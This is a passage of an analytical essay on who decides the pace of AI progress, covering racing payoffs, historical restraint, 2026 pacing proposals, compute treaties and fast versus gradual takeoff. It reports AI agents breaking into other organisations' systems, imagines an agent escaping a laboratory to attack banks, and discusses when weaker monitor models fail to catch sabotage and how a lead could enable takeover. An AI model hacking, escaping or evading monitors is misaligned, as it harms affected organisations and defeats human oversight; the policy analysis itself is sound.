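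The political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) questioned determinism from another direction in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, arguing that people can judge machines by their political qualities as well as their efficiency. In his best-known example, the planner Robert Moses built the bridges over Long Island's parkways too low for buses, which kept poor and Black New Yorkers from the beaches. Thistlebridge Library's *Langdon Winner* leaves open whether the story is accurate. But somebody had to choose the height of the bridges, and low bridges would have excluded people who couldn't afford cars.

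Kelly could accept most of this, since he thinks only the general type of an invention is inevitable. AI companies make choices like the one about the bridges when they decide whether a model may act without asking permission, or who can use its most dangerous abilities. Even if somebody were bound to build superintelligence, it would matter a great deal whether one company or fifty governments controlled it.

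### Bringing the singularity about on purpose

Drago also asks why anyone would recruit people for an inevitable cause, as Mechanize does at the end of its essay. A reasonable answer is that the founders expect full automation to bring medical cures and enormous wealth, and want these to arrive sooner.

Their position resembles that of an older movement, singularitarianism, which holds that the singularity is possible and desirable and that people should bring it about deliberately and in a way that benefits humanity. The word "singularitarian" first appeared in 1991 and meant anyone who believed in the singularity. In 2000, Yudkowsky turned singularitarianism into a programme of action with *The Singularitarian Principles*. That year he also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and at first he wanted to make superintelligence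 arrive faster. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine wouldn't automatically be benevolent, and he turned to the problem of making it friendly. Kurzweil uses "singularitarian" more loosely, for someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life.

The science journalist John Horgan has called the singularity a religious vision and borrowed the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase for it, "the rapture for nerds". The comparison explains some of the movement's enthusiasm, but people can build a machine for quasi-religious reasons too.

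However, the singularity wouldn't be deliberate just because people wanted it. If fifty groups hurried towards superintelligence, none of them would decide the pace of the whole transition.

### Would slowing down only buy time?

In a November 2026 post on Noahpinion, Noah Smith argues that if an intelligence explosion is possible, "it's going to happen". By his figures, if governments and companies halved the rate of progress, an explosion due in 2032 would come in 2037, and one due in 2028 would come in 2030. He thinks sufficiently frightened people could slow AI down but never halt it completely. He also expects alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, to fall behind as soon as an explosion begins, so a few extra years would achieve little.

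Smith is right about a simple slowdown. In the growth equation, halving the constant k doubles the time the whole curve takes but leaves the exponent r unchanged. The explosion would still happen, but later and, if the slowdown lasted, less abruptly.

But governments could set a minimum length for each round of improvement. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example a law required at least a year between generations of machines, so that inspectors could examine each one. After four years, computing speed would be 8 times its original level instead of infinite, and it would then double every year. By Ord's theorem, any enforced minimum length rules out a singularity, so a complete halt isn't the only way to prevent one. A single round could still bring a dangerously large gain, though. Somebody would also have to enforce the law, and if Smith is right that people can't enforce strict limits for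 long, his pessimism about a halt applies to this law too.

Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, objects to treating every delay as worthless. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force as either zero or unlimited, counting a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all and assuming that nothing could outweigh any incentive companies have to build AI.

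### Technologies people have held back

Grace argues that societies often hold back valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators, for instance, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can also be slow when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

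Barnett and colleagues reply that some kinds of restraint are easy. A country that gives up nuclear power can burn coal or gas instead. But nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries developed or stockpiled them despite efforts to limit their spread. The significance of each case of restraint therefore depends on what people gave up.

**Human cloning.** In 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned human cloning, and no birth of a cloned human has been confirmed. The bans have held without a binding world treaty, mainly because they harm hardly anyone's interests. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, so trying the same with people would have been cruel and expensive. Barnett and colleagues add that cloning would take decades to give a country any competitive advantage, and that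 only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. A cloned scientist would need twenty-five years to grow up and train, whereas a company can sell a new AI model within weeks of finishing it.

**Germline editing.** In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, a change their own children could inherit. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace considers human genetic modification a notable example of restraint, because countries barely pursue it even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement against it. The norm survived this violation because two edited children didn't give China or anyone else a lasting advantage. If the first violation of a ban on superintelligence succeeded, there might be no chance to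 punish it.

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments, which joined genes from different organisms. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. The pause held although nobody could enforce it. The field was small, public grants paid for much of the research, and the pause delayed researchers by only a few months. Frontier AI also depends on a fairly small number of experts, but they work for rival companies that have invested hundreds of billions of dollars.

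**Biological weapons.** The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the weapons. American generals gave up little, since germs act slowly and are hard to aim, and the country had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme ever. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory at Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992. The convention had no inspectors, and the same equipment can produce either vaccines or weapons.

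The last case is the most useful for thinking about AI, because an AI data centre can also serve very different purposes. Weapons laboratories were easier to hide than the huge data centres that train frontier models. But germ weapons had no paying customers, while a government that slowed AI would have to resist both its generals and some of its largest companies.

### How everyone's choices can produce what nobody chose

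Kelly's post on The Technium includes Winner's example of Sami reindeer herders in the Sevettijärvi region of Finland, who deliberately replaced their dogsleds and skis with snowmobiles. They neither chose nor intended the effects on the ecological and social relationships that their traditional culture depended on.

The herders didn't foresee those effects, but people can also end up with a result that they foresee perfectly well and don't want. Suppose two AI developers each decide whether to pace their work or race. Higher numbers are better, and each row shows what one developer gets from its own choice:

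| Own choice | Payoff if the other paces | Payoff if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after subtracting 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Without the subtraction, racing is better by 1 whatever the other developer does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paced. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, each developer chooses to race without choosing that both do.

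This is a problem for Marcus's argument that people can still switch AI off. His point about the Hugging Face break-in is fair, because a person at OpenAI launched the test and, as Marcus says, a physical firewall would have prevented the attack. But the people who could switch AI off include rival companies, and each controls only its own systems. If one developer stopped alone, its payoff would fall from 2 to 1. Marcus blames greed, but the payoffs needn't be money. A company that cared only about safety might still race if it thought its rival was reckless. Marcus also concedes that a future superintelligence could be out of control unless safety research improves radically, so people may not always be able to switch it off.

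With a penalty of 1.5 for racing, a developer gets 3 from pacing and 2.5 from racing if the other paces, and 1 from pacing and 0.5 from racing if the other races. Pacing is better in both cases, so both developers pace and get 3. They are as selfish as before, and neither incurs the penalty because neither races. The penalty could be a fine, for example, or losing access to new chips.

Grace doubts that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma at all, because racing might kill the winner too. In her model, building AI costs 1 unit, and a developer that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. If building also has a 50 percent chance of destroying everything, which costs each side 10, the average payoffs are:

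| Own choice | Payoff if the other doesn't build | Payoff if the other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Don't build | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each side now wants to do whatever the other does. With the same losses, building is always better if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent, and never better if it is above 90 percent. Between those levels, two developers who trusted each other could both hold back without penalty. They would also have to agree on the risk. If one put it at 10 percent and the other at 60 percent, the first would build regardless, and the second would then do better to build too.

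Grace made these numbers up and doesn't claim they describe the real world. She argues that the right strategy depends heavily on such assumptions. In another of her models, unsafe AGI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and half of any safety work also helps the rival. In that model, a developer whose rival puts everything into speed does best by putting everything into safety. It gives up its even chance of finishing first but brings the rival, now the likely winner, halfway to full safety.

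### What verification has to supply

A penalty deters racing only if developers think inspectors are likely enough to catch them. If inspectors catch a racer with probability p and the penalty is F, the expected penalty is pF, which must be more than the 1 unit a developer gains by racing. With a penalty of 1.5, inspectors must catch more than two thirds of racers. If they catch only half, the penalty must be above 2.

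False accusations further weaken the incentive to pace, because a developer that expects punishment anyway has less to lose by racing. If inspectors wrongly punish a pacing developer with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q)F > 1. With a penalty of 1.5 and a 10 percent chance of a false accusation, inspectors would have to catch more than 77 percent of racers.

Inspectors also need something to observe. A large training run takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could start by counting chips and checking how developers use them. But they couldn't detect an intelligence explosion driven by software alone by counting chips. They would have to see what the chips were doing and which experiments had worked, and companies guard those details closely, as Anthropic's redactions showed.

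Inspectors must also find a violation before the racer benefits from it. If a breakout took three months, annual inspections could easily miss it entirely. A possible breakout also makes racing more tempting. If a lone racer could gain 12 instead of 4, deterring it would require a penalty above 9 even if detection were certain, and a developer with superintelligence might be able to refuse the penalty.

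When the developers are companies, a government can impose the penalty by fining them or cutting off their supply of chips. If the government itself ordered the race, only other governments could penalize it.

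## Who has tried to decide the pace, and how?

The US government has refused to slow the companies already racing towards superintelligence, though it hasn't ordered anyone to race. When several AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, President Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today. Nvidia's Huang also disagreed with the call, while Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it, The Indian Express reports.

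### Decisions to go faster

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", which recommended faster permits for data centres and fewer rules for developers. A month later China's State Council announced its "AI Plus" plan, which set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Neither plan sets a date for superintelligence.

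AI companies set their own target dates. OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is in effect a decision to try to close the feedback loop, and The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards it. No US law requires a company to get permission before it automates its own research.

A government can also try to decide another country's pace. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. Such controls may slow Chinese developers, but they don't limit how fast American developers can move.

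### A ban with two conditions

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months (Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*), but no leading laboratory stopped.

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that letter, tried again on October 22, 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence call to prohibit its development. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* says the ban should stay until scientists widely agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among the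 signatories. The institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures.

The statement leaves open who would decide whether either condition had been met. Suppose 90 percent of AI researchers thought superintelligence was safe, but most specialists in AI safety disagreed. Governments could accept or deny that this was a consensus depending on whether they wanted to go ahead. Whose buy-in would count is also unclear, since Americans might accept superintelligence while Indians reject it. No government has adopted the prohibition, so nobody has had to settle these questions.

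Still, the second condition would let people outside the industry refuse superintelligence even if every expert considered it safe. None of the companies' own proposals would let them do that.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires the company to add safeguards as its models reach certain levels of capability and risk. Anthropic chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the results. Until February 2026, the policy also included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards weren't ready. That month, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had withdrawn the pledge and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

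The new policy calls for a pause mainly when a company has a long lead and would lose little by pausing. It may never call for one, since Amodei himself says that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

OpenAI wants thresholds that apply to every company. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. At the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

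Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability mostly by perplexity, which depends on how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four words that actually come next. Their geometric mean is the fourth root of their product, 1/256, which is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that mean, so here it is 4. A better model assigns higher probabilities to the actual words, so its perplexity is lower.

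Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is harder to dispute than a staff survey. But companies would have to use the same secret text, since a model trained on that text would predict it too well. Reinforcement learning can also make a model far better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its agents became much more dangerous. OpenAI acknowledges that companies would need other tests.

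### Staff who asked for brakes

Gao's remark that no company will stop alone came with "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 28, 2026. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatories at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 by the time Mowshowitz endorsed it a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

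*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a letter from workers who want tools for slowing AI "if it ever becomes necessary". They don't ask anyone to use those tools yet, and the letter leaves open who would decide that slowing AI had become necessary.

Many of the signatories held senior positions. Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some of the people asking for a way to slow every company could therefore have slowed their own immediately. They weren't necessarily being hypocritical if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Seven weeks later, Trump rejected a slowdown.

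### Pauses that nobody ordered

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic then halted its external hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it reported in August in "Improving our alignment and security efforts". OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. After another incident in September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, which Altman and Brockman said came "at a real competitive cost".

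Executives decided on all of these pauses and when to end them. The pauses were also narrow. Anthropic kept finishing internal models throughout the period, and METR found that the company was improving them about twice as fast as before. A pause in one kind of training can make the work safer without noticeably slowing the company.

OpenAI complains that it now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Those laboratories know equally little about OpenAI. A company that stops development can reassure its rivals only if it does so publicly and they believe it.

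### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei proposed a way to check such promises. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why he changed his mind about slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. By "pacing" he means that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outsiders should confirm they have done so. He doesn't mean that training should stop.

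The first step is for each company to give embedded outside evaluators, such as experts from METR, ongoing access much like an employee's, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that the evaluators could enter offices, use internal systems and publish their findings with few restrictions. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

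The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to produce less may be breaking antitrust law, even if they do it for safety, so Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions. The third step is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, which might cheat in secret.

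Only the first step has clearly begun, and it has been harder than it sounded. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. METR had already found that Anthropic refused a few of its requests for data during the autumn assessment. Evaluators also cannot stop a training run, so if they report that a company is breaking its promises, someone else has to act.

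Musk endorsed Amodei's call, but with a reservation that would change its meaning. According to Outlook India, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This would slow the spread of new capabilities without slowing their development. A company could withhold its best model from customers for a year while using it to build the next one.

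In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed the rules. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to want somebody else to set the limits and check them, even though it doesn't make his proposals bad.

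### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei went further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still called a halt or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but announced two limits on his own company. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and will postpone it again if security and alignment aren't good enough by then. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to making them safer, with more than 100 to follow. Smaller research projects continue, so the company will recover some of the lost time.

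Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts. The company had already told investors about the delay on October 26, when it said it had put off a new base model "for more than a month". That disclosure makes the delay more credible, because a company can get into serious legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus. But it doesn't show how long the delay is, or how much of it Anthropic would have needed anyway.

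The other limit is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that sets this period at 60 to 90 days for every frontier company and lets an agency extend it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The waiting period resembles the minimum length of a round in Ord's theorem, although both the 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90 days are much shorter than the year in the example based on Solomonoff.

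Suppose a company can't start on the next model until it can use the last one. The number of rounds it completes in a year then depends on the wait and on how long the rest of the work takes:

| Waiting period | Rounds a year if the rest takes six weeks | Rounds a year if the rest takes one week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 52 |
| 14 days | 6.5 | 17 |
| 60 days | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 90 days | 2.8 | 3.8 |

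At the slower pace of research, a 14-day wait makes a modest difference. A waiting period matters much more if AI shortens everything else. Cutting the rest of the work from six weeks to one would allow six times as many rounds without a wait, but just over a third more with a 90-day wait.

The real effect would be smaller than the table shows, because older models could keep doing research during the wait. A company could also make fewer, larger improvements, or argue that a new model doesn't advance the frontier. Anthropic sensibly exempts safety and alignment work, but that work is hard to separate from other research. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers began largely as alignment research, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell.

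Amodei's other principles for legislation would take more of the decision away from companies. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally, or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and the authorities could stop training or use if the risks were unacceptable or the safeguards were too weak for the model's abilities. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas.

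Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts that the reports and audits would constrain companies. He notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to satisfy a California law and another for its own use. If a regulator accepts whatever document a company writes, even a well-meaning company will learn to write one for the regulator. Amodei's principles would let the regulator stop a training run, but the regulator would also need enough experts to judge when to do so.

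### An accord and a hotline

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that day that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei thinks it encourages steps similar to his own first step. An auditor might find that a company's controls had failed, but the accord has no legal force. None of its measures sets a pace for AI development.

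Four days earlier, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*). Before a further summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would share good practices for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

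These aims don't limit what either country can build. A warning channel could still prevent a disaster if, for example, an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese banks, and Beijing had an hour to decide whether Washington had ordered the attack. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first agreement limiting nuclear missiles nine years later. If a limit on AI took as long, it would come in 2035.

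### How a binding international limit could work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would limit the computing used to train AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the elementary steps of a computer's arithmetic, and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under supervision. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, and let inspectors monitor its use.

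The number 16 makes sense because a cluster that small trains slowly. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them would need 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ in seven hours. Small owners can therefore do little harm alone, and inspectors can concentrate on the large clusters.

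The European Union already requires developers to notify the European Commission and assess a model's risks if training it takes more than 10²⁵ operations, but it doesn't limit how large a model they may train. A treaty limit would need much stricter enforcement, because breaking it could be so valuable.

Inspectors would begin with the supply of chips. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that print them, so a treaty organisation could record each chip as it left the factory and later check that it was where its owner said. But a country could break the treaty even if inspectors missed only 1 percent of its chips. If it had a million H100s and hid 10,000 of them, the hidden chips could reach the treaty's limit in three days. In two months they could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly the estimated size of GPT-4's training.

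Better algorithms would weaken the limit even if nobody cheated. If they keep tripling what the same hardware can do each year, then four years from now a legal run will achieve what takes 81 times as much computing today. The draft would therefore also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. Checking compliance with that restriction is much harder than counting chips, and inspectors would depend heavily on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The restriction would also mean telling scientists which ideas they may work on.

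In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed limiting the pace of AI development through chip design. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher in the group, described the plan to Nautilus. For perhaps ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models. They would instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run an existing model efficiently but can't perform some of the operations that training requires. The makers could also set the chips to run only approved models.

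This would let hospitals and offices keep using AI, and an inspector could learn a lot from a chip's design without seeing its owner's secrets. But stopping production would not affect the millions of training-capable chips already in data centres, so a treaty organisation would still have to monitor or remove those. Inference-only chips could also do part of the training. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing time goes to generating attempts at a task, which is inference, and only the updates that follow need the forbidden operations.

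Any of these schemes would need both governments to accept inspectors in their most valuable data centres. Negotiators would also have to persuade companies to give up their main product, which nuclear negotiators did not have to do. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

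### What the public wants, and who decides

Most Americans tell pollsters they would accept slower AI progress. In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 US adults whether the government should prioritize keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed.

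In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults specifically about superhuman AI. Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should develop it, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the present course, as Mowshowitz also notes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition, so Gallup's result is a safer guide, though it concerns a milder choice. Gallup's question mentioned slower development as a drawback but left out the possibility that China would go faster, which is Trump's argument. Support might fall if people had to weigh that too. Surveys of Americans also don't show what people in other countries would accept.

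A poll can influence legislators, but it doesn't bind anyone. Altman wrote on November 30 that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei agrees that society must have a say. No institution yet has a procedure for making this decision. American voters elected the president who refused a slowdown, so the refusal is formally a collective decision, though few can have based their 2024 votes on that question.

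In 2026, executives at a few companies decided to hold back particular American models, and they can also reverse those decisions. US export controls, which slow China's AI development, are the clearest case of a government deliberately slowing frontier AI.

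## What would follow from a gradual transition, and what from a sudden one?

Since nobody has yet set a pace for AI development as a whole, people have to prepare for a transition that might take thirty years or three months. Its speed would affect how well they could learn from mistakes, who would hold power, how most people would earn a living and how much say they would keep over events. A gradual transition would leave more time to deal with these issues, but it has its own dangers, which are easier to overlook.

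### Learning from mistakes

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two of them broke up in the air in early 1954. The authorities grounded the Comet. Investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked from fatigue. Engineers designed later jets to resist fatigue. The crashes killed dozens of people, but airlines hadn't replaced all their other aircraft with Comets when investigators found the cause.

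In a gradual transition, people could correct AI in much the same way. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, relies on this when he argues that the risks are manageable. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. Two of LeCun's premises are that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and that breakthroughs in AI spread too fast for anyone to keep a lasting advantage. He expects that if somebody sends an AI to manipulate you, your own AI assistant will block it like a spam filter, because the assistant will be at least as clever as the attacker.

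The spam filter works only if both sides have similar AI. In a sudden transition, an attacker might have a system far more capable than any assistant that people could buy.

Companies would also find it harder to test their safety methods in a sudden transition. Suppose a company uses an older model that it trusts to watch a new one for signs of sabotage, and this works until the new model is more than three times as capable as the old one. If each generation is 1.5 times as capable as the last, the method first fails when the older model is three generations behind. The company would probably see some minor sabotage, replace the older model and carry on. If the next generation is ten times as capable, the method fails immediately, on the most dangerous model the company has built. The company couldn't find this out beforehand, because the only model capable enough for the test is the one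 it is worried about. Ord gives this as a reason to fear recursive self-improvement, since society can't learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do if each release is a much bigger jump than the last.

Yampolskiy, who appeared on the same podcast, doubts that people can control superintelligence for long at any speed. He compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine because extremely complex software would have to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more, and there would be no second chance after an existential catastrophe. Koçak and colleagues found that he and LeCun agree about the present state of the technology and how bad extinction would be, but disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun's optimism would therefore be hard to maintain if he expected a sudden takeoff. Yampolskiy's pessimism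 depends less on speed, but it assumes that any bug could be fatal, which seems much less likely if people first meet each kind of failure in a weak system.

Competition may also push companies to hand most of their software research to AI agents, which could weaken human oversight and make accidents and misuse harder to find, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). If the agents ran ten times as many experiments and made errors at the same rate, the same staff would have ten times as many errors to investigate.

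But people sometimes fail to correct mistakes even when they have plenty of time. In 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made a lead additive for petrol. Americans could buy leaded petrol for their cars until the end of 1995, and the last country to sell it stopped in 2021. The companies that sold the additive profited, while the damage was spread thinly over billions of people. A gradual transition gives people time to correct mistakes, but someone with enough power must also be willing to correct them.

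### A century in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, use history to show how hard a fast transition would be for governments. Their paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines that all the discoveries of the century after 1925 had come within ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. People walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

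If everything had sped up equally, history would have followed the same course, because Kennedy would also have thought ten times as fast. But technology can speed up without people thinking faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest a second version, in which technology develops at its real pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Many institutions also have fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce meetings of its advisory committees at least 15 days ahead, and the meeting about the first Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. If technology advanced ten times as fast, as much progress would happen during those 15 days as now happens in five months.

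MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a decade is likely. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total thinking done by AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. Total research effort would therefore grow much faster once AI did as much research as people. Discoveries might not keep up, depending on the bottlenecks that sceptics of an intelligence explosion describe. They expect slow experiments to hold back drug development more than mathematics or computer science.

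This unevenness could be dangerous if threats come from the fast-moving fields and remedies from the slow ones. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the creation of risks more than it speeds up safety research, deliberation within companies, or society's efforts to understand what is happening. He cites Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt in support, but they are more hopeful. Their *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Forethought, 2025) argues that people can change the order in which new abilities arrive.

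Suppose AI can break into hospital software in March but can't reliably repair it until May. Hospitals will be vulnerable for two months, and if AI is improving quickly, that may be long enough for attackers to get far ahead. If researchers can finish the repair tool ten weeks earlier, which is a tiny change in the history of technology, the gap disappears.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest speeding up useful AI tools by collecting training data, building tests and providing more computing power. Their examples include tools that make forecasts, negotiate agreements, check whether countries are keeping to a treaty, and do safety research. One group can speed up a helpful tool without anyone else's agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous one usually requires many groups to cooperate. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that companies will soon build the most profitable tools anyway, so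 extra effort might bring those forward by only a few weeks. Tools that nobody is paying for could arrive months or years sooner.

Some tools might also speed up AI progress in general. In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt answer that tools such as automated negotiation have little to do with core AI progress. Their answer is reasonable for negotiation, but the concern is more serious for automated safety research, which is closer to the work that makes models more capable.

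### What a three-month lead is worth

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. He thought a takeoff lasting days or weeks would probably give one project such an advantage, because no rival would be taking off at the same time. If takeoff lasted many years, he expected several projects to be going through it at once.

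The leading AI companies are often only a few months apart. Suppose two developers have the same number of chips and follow exactly the same path, one three months behind the other. If capability doubles every *d* months, the leader is always 2^(3/*d*) times as capable as its rival:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability, as a multiple of the rival's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 |
| 3 months | 2 |
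| 1 month | 8 |
| 1 week | about 8,000 |

Suppose a developer needs 1,000 units of capability to disable another country's weapons and computer networks, and the leader reaches that level three months before its rival whether growth is fast or slow. If capability doubles every year, the rival has about 840 units when the leader reaches 1,000, and can probably defend itself. If capability doubles every month, the rival has only 125. By the time the rival reaches 1,000, the leader has 8,000 and may have found a way around any defence the rival can build. Ord also warns that the further ahead a lead of a few months puts the leader in capability, the more likely it is that the winner takes everything.

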